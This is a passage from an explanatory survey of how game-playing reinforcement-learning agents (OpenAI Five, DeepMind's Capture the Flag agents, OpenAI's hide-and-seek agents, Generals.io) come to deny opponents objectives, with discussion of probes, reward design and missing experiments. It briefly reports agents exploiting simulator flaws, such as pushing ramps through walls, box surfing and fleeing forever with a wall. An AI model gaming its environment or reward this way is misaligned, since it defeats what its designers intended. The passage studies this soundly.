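The win prediction was an exception. Berner and colleagues explain that, "for historical reasons", its errors did pass into the recurrent network, though with a very small weight. OpenAI was thus training the agent slightly to keep information about who would win, which makes it less surprising that a decoder could find it. This training could also have led the network to track towers, since they help predict the winner. The effect was probably minor because the weight was so small, but OpenAI did not measure it.

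OpenAI still used the output to choose heroes, which the two teams do in turn before a match. It calculated the predicted chance of winning for all 4,900,896 possible pairs of teams from the 17 available heroes, and a separate program searched these numbers for the best choice. In 2018 OpenAI let an audience pick a deliberately bad team for the agent. The agent's predicted chance of winning was 2.9 per cent before play and rose to 17 per cent at one point in the game, which the agent lost.

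In the first game against OG, the prediction fell at about five minutes, after the agent unexpectedly lost three heroes in close succession. It reached 95 per cent at about 18 minutes, after the agent killed three human heroes in a row. Forecasts like these require an estimate of who is ahead, but not any particular plan for winning. Berner and colleagues note that even fairly inexperienced spectators can make such an estimate.

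### Results from a thousand games

Raiman and colleagues tested the decoders on 1,000 self-play games, using hidden states from versions of the agent numbered 0 to 56,000. Berner and colleagues identify these versions as stages in the training of Rerun, not the agent that beat OG. The main measure was the F1 score, which combines the proportion of predictions that came true with the proportion of events that the decoder predicted.

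Prediction scores for the team's own objectives peaked at around version 10,000, while those for the enemy's objectives kept improving until the end. Rerun also kept getting stronger well after that peak, with its TrueSkill rating rising from 210 at version 15,000 to 258 at version 54,000.

In self-play, an attack by one side is an enemy objective for the other, so the two curves largely describe the same attacks from opposite sides. The defender has less information, because it sees the attackers only when they are near its own units and buildings. Learning to anticipate attacks could therefore take longer, even if the agent began watching for the enemy's goals as early as it began pursuing its own. Attacks may also have become more regular as play improved, which would make them easier to predict. Raiman and colleagues do not state whether each version played its own games or all versions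 were scored on the same ones, so the difficulty of the test may have changed along with the agent.

The F1 scores in Raiman and colleagues' plots lie roughly between 0.6 and 0.85, and the plots begin at version 0, before the agent had learned to play. Apparently, a decoder could make many correct predictions from the hidden states of an untrained network. This is plausible because even a network with random weights passes on some of what it observes, such as hero positions and tower health, and a decoder can learn to use that information. Only the improvement over that starting level can be credited to what the agent learned.

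The figure of 30 to 90 seconds comes from a different measurement. Raiman and colleagues chose a threshold, counted any output above it as a prediction, and recorded the earliest correct one before each event. Later versions tended to give earlier warnings. The method partly determines how early a warning can be, since the labels get smaller the further away the event is. If the threshold were 0.5, for example, a perfect decoder's output would first cross it 83 seconds before the event, even if the hidden state had contained the information for several minutes. Because one crossing is enough, the method could also count a fluctuation in the output as foresight.

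### The attacks on OG's towers

Raiman and colleagues also applied the decoders to the two games against OG. Shortly after 18 minutes in the first game, the decoders predicted that the agent's team would attack the towers in the middle lane. Fifty-five seconds later, the team was about to destroy those towers, and the predictions had come to include towers inside the enemy's base. The team attacked these after another 29 seconds.

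This is the most striking example in the paper, but the attack came just after the agent had killed three of OG's five heroes and gathered its own in the middle lane. Anyone who knew the game would have expected an attack there. The decoder's prediction may have relied on the agent's plan or on the same facts a spectator would use.

The predictions could also fade. In the second game the decoders predicted an attack on a tower at the top of the map and then, 27 seconds later, on another at the edge of the enemy's base. After a further 36 seconds an enemy hero arrived to defend, and the second prediction disappeared. Berner and colleagues describe two similar moments from the first game:

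- Two heroes, Gyrocopter and Crystal Maiden, attacked an outer tower, and the prediction that they would help to destroy it rose. Human players chased them away and it fell to zero. The agent's creeps destroyed the tower half a minute later.
- All five heroes attacked a tower in the middle lane. Just before it fell, a few defenders appeared, and most of the agent's heroes chased them a fair distance. The predictions for those heroes dropped.

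Berner and colleagues describe the first case as a change of plan. The hidden state kept up with events, and it contained information about individual heroes as well as towers, since the prediction fell to zero for a tower that was about to be destroyed anyway. When one or two heroes were missing from a predicted attack, the replay showed them busy elsewhere. But the agent could see defenders arrive, so the output would also have fallen if the decoder had only learned that heroes seldom finish off a defended tower.

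### Why the information might be there

Like any probe, a decoder shows only what information is present. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a study of future events in the internal activity of language models, points out that such information may reflect anticipation or may just be useful for a current prediction. In OpenAI Five, it was useful for the value function's estimate of future reward, because the fall of any tower raised that reward for one team and lowered it for the other. The value function and the policy shared a recurrent network, so errors in both shaped the hidden state. Training therefore favoured keeping information about coming tower losses in the network, even if the policy never used it.

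Raiman and colleagues do not report a baseline probe trained on the agent's raw observations, which would have narrowed the possible explanations for their result. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) included this baseline in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, their study of an agent playing the puzzle game Sokoban, to measure how well a probe could predict without using the agent's internal state. Raiman and colleagues also used multi-layer decoders, which can do more of the calculation themselves than the linear probes that Bush and colleagues used.

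The enemy-objective decoders can show that the hidden state predicts the enemy will take a tower, but not that the agent is trying to prevent it. An agent that defends its towers needs to anticipate attacks, and so does an agent that abandons a threatened tower to take one elsewhere. The labels also count an enemy objective only when the building falls. If the decoder predicts that a tower will fall and the agent's heroes then drive the attackers away for good, the prediction is scored as a false alarm. The score therefore measures how well the hidden state anticipates losses that the agent failed to prevent, and does not count successful denials.

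*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) defines planning towards an internally represented goal as consistently selecting behaviour by predicting whether it will lead to a favoured set of outcomes. The decoders provide evidence of something like prediction, but they do not show that the agent chose actions by comparing their predicted results.

### The missing intervention

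Swapping internal patterns, as described for the castles, would also work for forecasts of enemy attacks. The researcher would have to edit the hidden states of all five heroes and repeat the edit at each step so that new observations did not immediately undo it. If the heroes then went to defend a tower that nobody was attacking, the forecast was guiding their defence. If their behaviour stayed the same, the policy was probably relying on something else, or the researcher had edited the wrong part of the hidden state.

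The test would need controls, and *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) sets out several for a related kind of network: comparing the edit with no edit, a random edit and an edit aimed at the wrong target. The edit should also start the intended course of events, because a change in the probe's next reading alone does not show that the edit affects what happens later. In the Dota 2 case, a random edit of the same size should not send the heroes to the wrong tower.

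*Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) suggests that such tests are feasible. An agent usually needed about 250 steps to settle into its learned behaviour, but inserting a hidden state from a successful run cut this to 50. Randomising the most important dimensions of the inserted state removed the speed-up.

An experiment on simulated driving comes closer to the question about enemy objectives. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, edited a network's internal prediction of where another car would go. For the driver trained by reinforcement learning, the edit changed the planned path of its own car in 37 of 58 cases. They read that path from the network with a second probe, so the result does not show how the car would then have driven.

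A successful edit of OpenAI Five could show that a forecast of losing a tower causes the heroes to defend it, but the reward for towers would still explain why they do. To tell a learned objective from a written one, researchers would need to run the same test on an agent without that reward, such as the five-hero agent that OpenAI trained only on winning and losing. Raiman and colleagues did not analyse that agent.

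No one appears to have published a reanalysis of OpenAI Five's hidden states. In 2025, Bush and colleagues showed that editing an agent's internal plan could change its route in Sokoban. They described their work as the first non-behavioural evidence of planning in an agent without an explicit model of its environment, and did not cite Raiman and colleagues.

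## Capture the Flag: reward weights that evolved during training

OpenAI and Tencent decided by hand how much each event was worth to their agents, while DeepMind left part of that decision to a process of selection. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018, published in *Science* in 2019), Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues trained agents to play Capture the Flag in a modified version of the video game Quake III Arena. They called the agents FTW, short for "For The Win".

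Each of the two teams has a flag in its base. To score a capture, a player must touch the enemy's flag, carry it home and run into its own flag there. The team with more captures after five minutes wins. Players can also tag opponents. A tagged player drops any flag it is carrying and is sent back to its base after a delay. A dropped flag returns home at once if its own team touches it, but an opponent can pick it up first and keep carrying it.

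These rules make denial part of almost everything a player does. A capture counts only if the scoring team's own flag is at its base, so an agent that takes the enemy's flag prevents the enemy from scoring while that flag is away, even if the agent never gets it home. Returning its own flag forces the enemy to steal it again and lets the agent's team score.

The agents trained in teams of two, saw only the screen image and chose an action 15 times a second. They had no recordings of human games, so they could not have learned by imitating people. The map changed with every game, so an agent could not memorise where the bases were.

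### Two levels of training

At the lower level, each agent learned by ordinary reinforcement learning from an internal reward,

r_t = w(ρ_t)

where ρ_t is the signal the game gives when an event occurs at time t, and w is a table with one number, or weight, for each of 13 events. The upper level adjusted these weights so that agents trained on them would win more games.

The upper level used population-based training. DeepMind trained 30 agents at once, playing with and against each other, and estimated their strength from the results. At intervals it compared one agent with another. If the agent's estimated chance of winning was below 70 per cent, the loser copied the winner's policy, reward weights and training settings, such as how fast it learned. Each copied weight then had a 5 per cent chance of changing by 20 per cent, up or down. The agent had to play 1,000 games before its weights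 could change again.

The supplement to the paper lists the events, the sign that DeepMind gave each one, and the points that Quake awards by default:

| Event | Sign | Default points |
|---|---|---|
| The agent captures the flag | + | 6 |
| A teammate captures the flag | + | 5 |
| The agent tags an opponent who has the flag | + | 2 |
| The agent tags an opponent without the flag | + | 1 |
| The agent picks up the flag | + | 1 |
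| The agent returns its team's flag | + | 1 |
| A teammate picks up the flag | + | 0 |
| A teammate returns the flag | + | 0 |
| An opponent tags the agent while it has the flag | - | 0 |
| An opponent tags the agent while it has no flag | - | 0 |
| Opponents capture the flag | - | 0 |
| Opponents pick up the flag | - | 0 |
| Opponents return their flag | - | 0 |

Each weight started at a random size between 0.1 and 10, with the sign from the table. Multiplying a weight by 0.8 or 1.2 never changes its sign, so selection could make the penalty for an enemy capture larger or smaller, but could not turn it into a reward.

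### What people chose and what selection chose

Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) later wrote in *Capture the Flag* that the agents learn from a single signal per match, whether their team won, and can generate "their own internal goals". This is true only of the upper level of training. At the lower level, the agents received rewards for events that people had listed, including enemy captures, enemy pick-ups and the return of a stolen flag. An agent that defends its flag is therefore pursuing an objective named in its reward, not an emergent one.

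The sizes of the weights determine how much attack an agent will give up for defence. Suppose that guarding the base for the next few seconds would cut the chance of an enemy capture by 20 percentage points, while leaving to raid the enemy's base would add 25 points to the agent's chance of picking up the flag. If both weights have size 1, raiding is worth 0.25 and guarding 0.20, so the agent raids. If the penalty for an enemy capture doubles, guarding is worth 0.40 and the agent stays. This trade-off was set by a search for weights that helped agents win, rather than by anyone at DeepMind, so FTW lies between a hardcoded reward and an emergent objective.

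Searching for rewards in this way is an older idea. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, simulated a creature whose fitness rose only while it was not hungry. Food and water were in separate places, and a thirsty creature could not eat. They tried 3,240 reward functions and measured how much fitness each produced over the creature's lifetime. Every function that beat the best purely fitness-based one included a penalty for thirst, although thirst did not count towards fitness. The size of the penalty mattered too, because some functions made drinking so rewarding that the creature ate too little.

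In that experiment, water was only a means to fitness, but the learner received a direct penalty for lacking it. FTW has the same structure. At the upper level, an enemy capture is bad only because it makes losing more likely, while at the lower level it is bad in itself. An FTW agent could therefore learn to prevent captures even when they no longer affect the result, such as in the last seconds of a game its team is winning by ten flags. Jaderberg and colleagues did not report a test of this.

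FTW's rewards are not potential-based, so there is no guarantee that the policy that maximises them is also the best policy for winning. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists no such guarantee for a similar two-level method that tunes shaping weights towards the true reward.

Newer systems give the search more freedom. In *R^2E* (2026), a language model writes candidate reward functions from the environment's code and a description of the task, and the system keeps the best five for further evolution. *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* (2025) trains the program that proposes rewards, scoring it by how well the resulting agent performs. With a method like *R^2E*, the search could even choose which events to reward, which would make it harder to tell which objectives people had written in.

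### How much the evolved weights helped

DeepMind compared three kinds of reward. An agent rewarded only for the game's result stayed near a random player's rating. An agent trained on Quake's default points improved, then levelled off below strong human players. FTW, whose reward weights evolved during training, passed the average human after about 100,000 games and strong humans after about 180,000. In a tournament with 40 human players, pairs of FTW agents captured on average 16 more flags per game than pairs of humans.

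The first agent's failure is limited evidence about win/loss rewards, because its training heavily discounted delayed rewards. The supplement gives a discount factor of 0.99 per step, which halves the weight of a reward for every 4.6 seconds of delay. A win one minute away therefore counts for about a ten-thousandth of its value. OpenAI lengthened the horizon to an hour when it trained its five-hero agent only on whether it won or lost. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also reports superhuman play from a win/loss reward.

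FTW also differed from the agent trained on default points in more than its reward. It learned in a population, and its network had two recurrent parts, one of which updated more slowly than the other to help it remember and act consistently. A test called "fetch", which is Capture the Flag without opponents, separates these changes:

| Agent | Flags per match in fetch |
|---|---|
| Default points, self-play | 9 |
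| Default points, population | 14 |
| Evolved weights, population | 23 |
| Evolved weights, population, two-speed network | 37 |

Replacing the default points with evolved weights raised the score in fetch from 14 to 23, but fetch has no enemy to defend against. The evolved weights also covered more events, since the default points give zero to seven of the 13, including all five penalties. Some of the improvement may have come from covering more events, and evolution may have contributed little. The supplement does not include the run DeepMind would have needed to check this, with fixed weights on all 13 events.

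The FTW agents also tagged more accurately than humans, hitting with 80 per cent of their tags compared with 48 per cent, and reacted faster when an opponent came into view. Accurate tagging makes a flag easier to guard. But fast reflexes did not fully explain the agents' success. When DeepMind trained agents with a built-in delay of 267 milliseconds, strong human players still won only 21 per cent of their games against them.

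### The late rise in defence

Jaderberg and colleagues followed the population through 450,000 games. Early on, the agents had a large reward weight on picking up the enemy's flag. That weight later fell, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for an enemy capture each roughly doubled. Defence of the home base became more common again towards the end of training, which they describe as consistent with the larger penalty.

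To measure behaviour, the researchers cut games into two-second pieces and described each step with 56 yes/no facts about things such as which room the agent was in, whether it could see an opponent and who held each flag. A neural network compressed each piece into 128 numbers, and a statistical model sorted the pieces into 32 clusters. The researchers then inspected the clusters and named some of them, including "home base defence", "opponent base camping" and "teammate following".

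One advantage of the method is that nobody specified defence as a behaviour to look for. The agents also played these games against the same scripted bots at every stage, so the late increase cannot have come from facing more aggressive opponents in the test. But a cluster groups pieces of play that look alike, and two seconds of play may not be enough to tell whether an agent standing near its own flag is protecting it, waiting to complete a capture or looking for someone to tag.

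Earlier in training, agents camped in the enemy's base, waiting for the flag to reappear so that they could take it again immediately. They earned a reward for every pick-up, and the weight on pick-ups was high early in training, which explains camping more directly than an intention to deny the enemy does. Camping can look like deliberate denial because it deprives the enemy of its flag and therefore of the chance to score.

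However, the reward cannot fully explain camping. Jaderberg and colleagues saw it only in agents with the two-speed network, although the reward weights of agents with the simpler network also evolved. Agents that camp give up other rewards while they wait, and those with the simpler network may have been worse at keeping this up.

Teammate following became common midway through training and then mostly disappeared. The agents behaved most like humans after 200,000 games and had become less like them by the end of training.

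### Did the larger penalty cause the defence?

The increased penalty could have changed the agents' behaviour. They learned from it directly, and the earlier example shows that doubling it could change whether guarding or raiding is the better choice. But the evidence is two curves that rose over the same period, and other explanations fit them.

Better opponents could have increased both the penalty and the defence without either causing the other. As the population got better at stealing flags, guarding the base would have prevented more captures, so agents could have learned to defend more even with constant reward weights. The same change would have favoured agents with a larger penalty.

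The tagging reward is another candidate, because it doubled too. Enemies have to come to the base to steal the flag, so an agent could spend more time there to tag them.

The copying process also makes it hard to attribute an agent's success to any single weight. An agent that fell behind copied both the winner's policy and its reward weights. If the winner was strong because of skills it had already learned, its weights spread whether or not they had helped. *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues, 2025) found that copying the better agents greatly improved performance on simulated control tasks even when no settings changed, because it spread the results of lucky training runs.

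A weight can double by chance. With at least 1,000 games between changes, a line of descent could pass through at most about 450 rounds. Each round had a 5 per cent chance of changing a given weight, so over 450 rounds it would change about 22 times. If increases and decreases were equally likely and the weight had no effect on winning, it would still end up at least twice its starting size about one time in seven. Fewer rounds would make this rarer. Averaging over the 30 agents does not rule out a chance increase, because agents that copy one another share ancestors.

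Results from a second game make pure accident less likely. In *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*, Liu, Lever and colleagues (2019) used the same approach to train two-player teams in simulated football, with separate weights for scoring a goal and conceding one. The penalty for conceding fell towards zero early in training and rose again near the end. They summarise this as agents learning to score first and to defend later. Perhaps players learn little from a penalty for conceding while they can barely control the ball, and learn more from it once opponents score regularly.

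Selection may still be too crude to tune every weight. *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football* (2021) describes an attempt to encourage coordination with additional shaping rewards. The resulting players did worse overall than those trained with the standard rewards, and evolution in a population of 16 seemed to tune the larger set of weights poorly. FTW had about twice as many agents, but it also had 13 reward weights to tune alongside its other settings.

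Separating the weights from the policies would help. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018) did this in a study of cooperation, *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*. They evolved reward networks in one population and policies in another, and made new pairings for each game, so a reward network could not succeed just by staying attached to one good policy.

The simplest test for FTW would take one agent late in training and continue training two copies of it against the same opponents, one with the larger penalty and one with the penalty held at its early value. If only the first copy defended more, the penalty would be the cause. Jaderberg and colleagues did not report such an experiment.

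### Flags inside the network

The researchers looked for knowledge of the game inside the agents. They wrote 40 yes/no questions, such as whether the agent had the flag or whether its teammate was in view, and applied each one to five moments, from 20 frames in the past to 20 frames in the future, for a total of 200 features. They then trained a linear probe to predict each feature from the network's internal state.

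The probe for whether both flags were lying away from their bases scored 91 per cent for FTW and 70 per cent for the self-play agent trained on default points, where 50 per cent is guessing and 100 per cent is perfect. Information about the agent's own base appeared first in training, followed by information about the enemy's base and picking up the flag. The team also probed an untrained network for comparison.

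Some information was concentrated in single neurons. One was active when an opponent held the agent's flag, and another when the agent's teammate held the enemy's flag. The researchers counted a neuron as highly selective if a threshold on its activity identified a game state with more than 97 per cent accuracy. FTW had four such neurons, while the agent trained on default points had two.

A neuron that registers the theft of the flag is consistent with an agent that acts to get it back, but it may only have recorded what the agent had just been shown. The screen displays the status of the flags, and the network also received its own previous reward as an input. That reward included a penalty at the moment an opponent picked up the flag. DeepMind did not report testing whether the agent's behaviour changed when the neuron was switched off, or when it was activated while the flag was safe.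 The probes also covered little more than the next second, so they can't show whether the agent made plans as long as those Raiman and colleagues examined in OpenAI Five.

### Two testers and one map

The changing maps are better evidence that defence was more than a fixed routine. The agents played well on maps they had never seen, where a memorised path would not have led to the base. Once an agent had found the entrances to both bases on an indoor map, it mainly recalled memories it had formed there. Indoor maps colour each team's base red or blue, so finding the base did not require much abstraction, but the agents could reach it from new directions.

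Two professional games testers found a limit to this flexibility when they teamed up against a pair of FTW agents on one complicated map that DeepMind had kept out of training. After six hours they could win consistently, having studied and mapped the agents' preferred routes and coordinated their captures to avoid them. IEEE Spectrum noted that this result appeared in a supplementary document, not in the *Science* paper itself.

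A defender that worked out how the enemy might reach its flag should have started covering the other routes after losing several flags that way. The FTW agents did not adapt enough to stop the testers. They could not learn from one game to the next because DeepMind had stopped their training, while the testers could discuss every defeat. The agents generally defended well, but they relied on habits that a patient opponent could discover.

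When the map changed after every game, the testers lost most of their advantage. Even after 12 hours of practice they won only 25 per cent of games and drew 6.3 per cent.

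## Hide-and-seek: taking away the opponents' tools

Agents in a hide-and-seek game built at OpenAI learned to deny their opponents the ramps that those opponents used to climb over walls. Unlike the flag that the Capture the Flag agents defended, the ramps were not part of the reward. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues trained two teams in a simulated playground with fixed walls, movable boxes and ramps (*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, 2019). One team, the hiders, tries to stay out of sight of the other, the seekers. Any agent can drag an object or lock it in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it.

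A game lasts 240 steps. For the first 96, the preparation phase, the seekers cannot move, so the hiders have time to run away or rearrange the objects. The reward has three parts:

- On each step after preparation, every hider receives +1 if all the hiders are out of sight and -1 if a seeker sees any of them. Seekers receive the opposite.
- During preparation, everyone receives zero.
- An agent that strays outside a square 18 metres across receives -10.

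OpenAI stresses in its own account that agents get no reward for touching, moving or locking an object. The agents began with random networks and learned only by playing each other, so they could not have copied people.

Like OpenAI Five's reward, the hide-and-seek reward is zero-sum, but it depends only on whether the hiders are visible. A ramp affects the reward only once an agent learns to use it.

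The first playground had no boundary, according to *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of researchers' anecdotes. The hiders grabbed a wall and ran backwards with it forever, so the seekers never saw them. The researchers then enclosed the playground and added the penalty for leaving it, presumably as a backup. Closing off this escape gave the hiders a reason to use the objects inside.

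### From chasing to locked ramps

Baker and colleagues identified six strategies, each of which changed what the other team had to do. The counts below are approximate totals since the start of training.

| Games played | New strategy | What it changed for the other team |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | Seekers chase and hiders run away | Anything that blocks the view helps hiders |
| 25 million | Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them | Seekers need a way over the walls |
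| 100 million | Seekers use ramps to climb into shelters | Ramps become worth removing |
| 110 million | Hiders take the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them there | Seekers need another way in |
| 380 million | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter | Loose boxes become dangerous |
| Later still | Hiders lock all the boxes before building their shelter | Seekers have nothing left to ride |

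The ride, which the researchers called box surfing, worked because the simulation let an agent push itself along even when it was not standing on the ground. Hiders also exploited the simulation. By pushing a ramp into a corner at the right angle, they could force it through the outer wall and out of the game. This denied the seekers more than locking the ramp did, because they could still use a locked ramp by bringing a box to it.

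Ramp locking is an unusually clear case of denial. The hiders do not need the ramps for their shelter, and moving them uses up preparation time. They must also act while every reward is zero and before the seekers have tried to use a ramp. The hiders benefit only later, by staying out of sight for more steps, and only if the seekers would otherwise have climbed in.

Some invented numbers show how much depends on the seekers. After preparation, 144 steps remain. Suppose that hiders with a finished shelter stay hidden for all of them unless the seekers use a ramp, in which case the seekers get in after 60 steps and keep the hiders in view for the other 84. Each hider then scores 60 - 84 = -24 instead of 144. Suppose also that hiders who stop to remove the ramps fail to finish their shelter in 5 per cent of games, and spend all 144 steps in view when that happens. If the seekers would use a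 ramp in a fraction q of games, a hider's average score, without discounting, is:

- leaving the ramps: 144 - 168q
- removing the ramps: 0.95 × 144 - 0.05 × 144 = 129.6

Removing the ramps lowers the hiders' score by 14.4 points if the seekers never climb and raises it by 153.6 points if they always climb. Removing the ramps and leaving them in place give equal scores when seekers climb in about 9 per cent of games.

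In this way, competition between learners can create a new objective without any change to the reward. At 50 million games the hiders could already drag and lock boxes, but they had little to gain from doing the same to ramps because the seekers had not yet learned to climb them. Once the seekers could climb, q rose and the advantage of removing ramps became positive. The hiders responded in only about 10 million games, whereas the seekers had taken 75 million to discover ramps after shelters appeared. The hiders were perhaps faster because they already had the necessary skills and only had to apply them to a different object. Box surfing later gave the hiders the same reason to keep boxes from the seekers.

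Kanitscheider and Edwards (2022) offer some informal support for this account in a later paper, *AutoDIME*. They noticed that when a new skill appeared in hide-and-seek, the agents' value estimates shifted quickly in most situations, but their choice of actions often changed little except at a few decisive moments, such as when an agent picked up a ramp.

The timing of the reward also made ramp locking easier to learn than early decisions in Dota 2. Agents received a reward on every step after preparation, and the discount factor was 0.998 per step. When an agent acted on the first step of the game, the first reward after preparation therefore still counted for about 83 per cent of its full value. With the factor of 0.99 that DeepMind used in Capture the Flag, it would have counted for 38 per cent.

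### When the hiders fail to learn it

The same reward did not always lead to ramp locking. The batch size, which is the amount of play the learning algorithm uses for each adjustment to the network, also had to be large enough. OpenAI found that runs with batch sizes of 8,000 and 16,000 never reached ramp locking in the number of games allotted to them. From 32,000 upwards, larger batches greatly shortened training time but had little effect on the number of games needed. Small batches may have failed because useful accidents with ramps are rare at first, and noise from everything else in a small batch obscures them.

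During training, the value function also received the positions of objects and agents that were hidden from the policy. When Baker and colleagues removed this extra information, ramp defence did not appear. A hider inside a shelter usually cannot see where the ramps are, so a value function restricted to the hider's view would be poor at distinguishing a game in which the ramps are safely locked from one in which a seeker is dragging a ramp towards the wall.

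The researchers normally changed the layout and objects from game to game. When they reduced this randomisation, fewer of the six strategies emerged, and hiders sometimes settled for something simpler, such as running away with a box as a movable shield. As in Capture the Flag, the changing layouts also make it unlikely that the hiders had memorised movements, although they could still have learned a general routine of fetching and locking any ramp.

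Kanitscheider and Edwards measured how reliably these strategies appear. They used a smaller version of the game, with two hiders, two seekers, one ramp and a single room in the corner, but enlarged that version's original playground to make lucky discoveries rarer. Hiders in this version usually drag the ramp into the room and barricade the doors. With objects placed at random, seekers learned to use the ramp in 60 per cent of training runs, and hiders learned to take it away in only 25 per cent.

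The researchers then added a "teacher", a second learner that chose where the boxes and ramp started. They rewarded it for finding situations in which two copies of the agents' value function disagreed, since disagreement suggests that the agents still have something to learn. With the teacher, seekers learned to use the ramp in every run, and hiders learned to remove it in 89 per cent of runs. The agents' own reward was the same in both conditions. With at least eight runs per condition, the percentages are rough, but they show that agents can be unlikely to learn denial even when their reward makes it worthwhile.

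Mei, Fu and colleagues (2023) reproduced ramp locking in *SRL*, using the original settings with their own training software, and reached it up to five times faster than OpenAI had. Their agents also learned it on a playground twice the size, though this took almost twice as long with the same computing resources. The replication is not fully independent, since Yi Wu is also an author of the OpenAI paper. *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* (2023) describes hiders in the one-room game that either move the ramp indoors or push it far from the wall and lock it. How hiders remove the ramp varies with the rules and the run, but the effect on the seekers is the same. These agents were trained separately, however, so the variety does not show that any one of them would switch methods if its usual one stopped working.

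### Curiosity without an opponent

Competition might be unnecessary if agents can discover what objects do by exploring. Baker and colleagues tested this by training agents with intrinsic motivation, a reward for exploration that does not depend on any task. They counted how often an agent had visited each state and rewarded it for reaching rare ones. In the simplest setup, a state consisted only of the boxes' positions, so agents were directly rewarded for moving boxes to new places. In another, the state included everything that the hide-and-seek agents could observe.

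The curious agents moved objects around, but OpenAI describes their behaviour as seemingly undirected, and their interactions with objects became less meaningful as the description of the state grew more complex. The earlier calculation would suggest this, because curiosity gives an agent a reason to move a ramp somewhere new, but no reason to prefer a place where a seeker cannot use it. But the comparison relied partly on judging behaviour by eye, and it compared competition with only certain kinds of curiosity.

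For a more quantitative comparison, the researchers gave the trained agents new tasks that tested memory and counting, such as locking boxes in the right order, or construction, such as building a shelter around an object. In three of the five tasks, agents that had played hide-and-seek learned faster and ended with higher rewards than agents trained on curiosity or from scratch, though the gains were not dramatic. OpenAI notes that the agents could place objects precisely enough to build shelters in the original game, but a little extra training was not enough for them to use that skill elsewhere. It suspects that their skills were "entangled" and so hard to adapt.

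None of the tasks involved denying an opponent anything, so they do not test whether the agents that locked ramps had learned a more general idea of taking away useful tools. Still, if shelter building was tied so closely to the original game, ramp locking may have been too. An agent can reliably remove ramps in many different layouts without having learned to take away other tools, such as ladders.

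### Seekers that cannot climb

Baker and colleagues do not report testing whether the trained hiders would still lock ramps against seekers that cannot use them, and no one else appears to have published such a test.

The order in which the strategies appeared is some evidence that the hiders cared about ramps only as a means to an end. They learned to lock boxes long before they regularly locked ramps, which they did only after seekers began using them to climb. But a preference can outlast the reason it developed, so the training history does not settle what the finished agents would do if that reason disappeared.

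Researchers could start by pairing the fully trained hiders with a saved copy of the seekers from about 50 million games into training, when seekers could not yet climb ramps. The hiders would probably still lock the ramps, but the result would be hard to interpret. Seekers stand still during preparation, so the hiders could not tell that these seekers cannot climb, and would be taking a precaution that had worked against almost every recent opponent.

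Training the hiders further against the old seekers would be more informative. In the invented example, locking ramps now loses them 14.4 points per game, so they should gradually stop doing it if their choices still depend on what wins. A better experiment would train hiders against a mixture of seekers that can climb and seekers that cannot, with a visible mark on those that cannot. If hiders understood the mark but still spent time on ramps when facing marked seekers, they would be doing something their reward no longer supported. The keys-and-chests experiment was designed to find this kind of behaviour.

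Kanitscheider and Edwards may have nearly had suitable data. They drew each side's policy from an earlier stage of training 10 per cent of the time, to stop the agents from cycling through the same strategies. Some hiders that removed ramps must have met seekers from before ramp use, but the published measurements do not separate those games from the rest.

In a recent follow-up, *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025) trained racing drones with a sparse reward for winning, and the drones learned to block their rivals as well as overtake them. Blocking is a form of denial because it keeps a rival from the path it would otherwise take. To some degree, their policies also worked against opponents they had not met in training.

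*AgentGarten* (2026) returned to hide-and-seek with pretrained AI models that write short programs to control their characters and keep notes on what they learn. They played in rounds of five games. Hiders built shelters by round 4, and seekers used a ramp by round 10. The paper warns against comparing these results directly with the millions of games in the original, because the models already knew what ramps and walls are for. For the same reason, a model that removed a ramp might simply be applying human knowledge. The paper's list of milestones ends at ramp use and does not include ramp defence.

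## Generals.io: the same game with and without reward for territory

In hide-and-seek, Baker and colleagues trained hiders without a ramp reward but did not train a second set with one for comparison. Research on Generals.io, a browser game about territory, has come closer to such a comparison. *Artificial Generals Intelligence* (Straka and Schmid, 2025) describes an agent rewarded for having more land, army and castles than its opponent. With Viliam Lisý, Straka and Schmid then trained a much stronger agent on a reward for the result alone. They describe it in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*. They also ran a smaller experiment in which the agents differed only in their reward.

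### Land, castles and hidden generals

Two players compete on a grid of up to 23 by 23 cells. Each starts with a single cell, called the general, and wins by capturing the other player's general. On each turn, a player can move army units to an adjacent cell, which claims the cell if it is empty. If enemy units hold it, the two sides cancel one for one, and the larger force keeps the cell with its remaining units.

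Generals and captured castles each produce one unit every other turn. Each ordinary cell produces one unit for its owner every 50 turns. The 9 to 11 castles start neutral, and capturing one uses up 40 to 50 units. The castle takes 80 to 100 turns to replace them, and its new owner is easier to attack in the meantime.

Players see only their own cells and the cells next to them. A scoreboard shows each side's total land and army but not their location, so players have to work out where the enemy general is.

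Denial is a common strategy among human players. The *Generals.io 1v1 Guide* on the players' wiki points out that taking a neutral cell improves the land balance by one, while taking an enemy cell improves it by two. Taking an enemy cell both gains land and denies it to the enemy, so a count of captured cells can't show which an agent was after. Using units to keep the enemy out of a neutral castle would be clearer evidence of denial, since it gains no land.

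### A score that rises when the enemy loses land

Straka and Schmid downloaded 347,000 recorded games, kept 16,320 that involved at least one highly rated player, and trained a network to predict the human players' next moves. The agent then improved through self-play.

For the self-play stage they added potential-based shaping to the reward of +1 for a win and -1 for a loss. The potential was

Φ = 0.3 φ(land) + 0.3 φ(army) + 0.4 φ(castles)

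where each φ compares the two players:

φ(x) = log(own x / enemy x) / log(maximum ratio)

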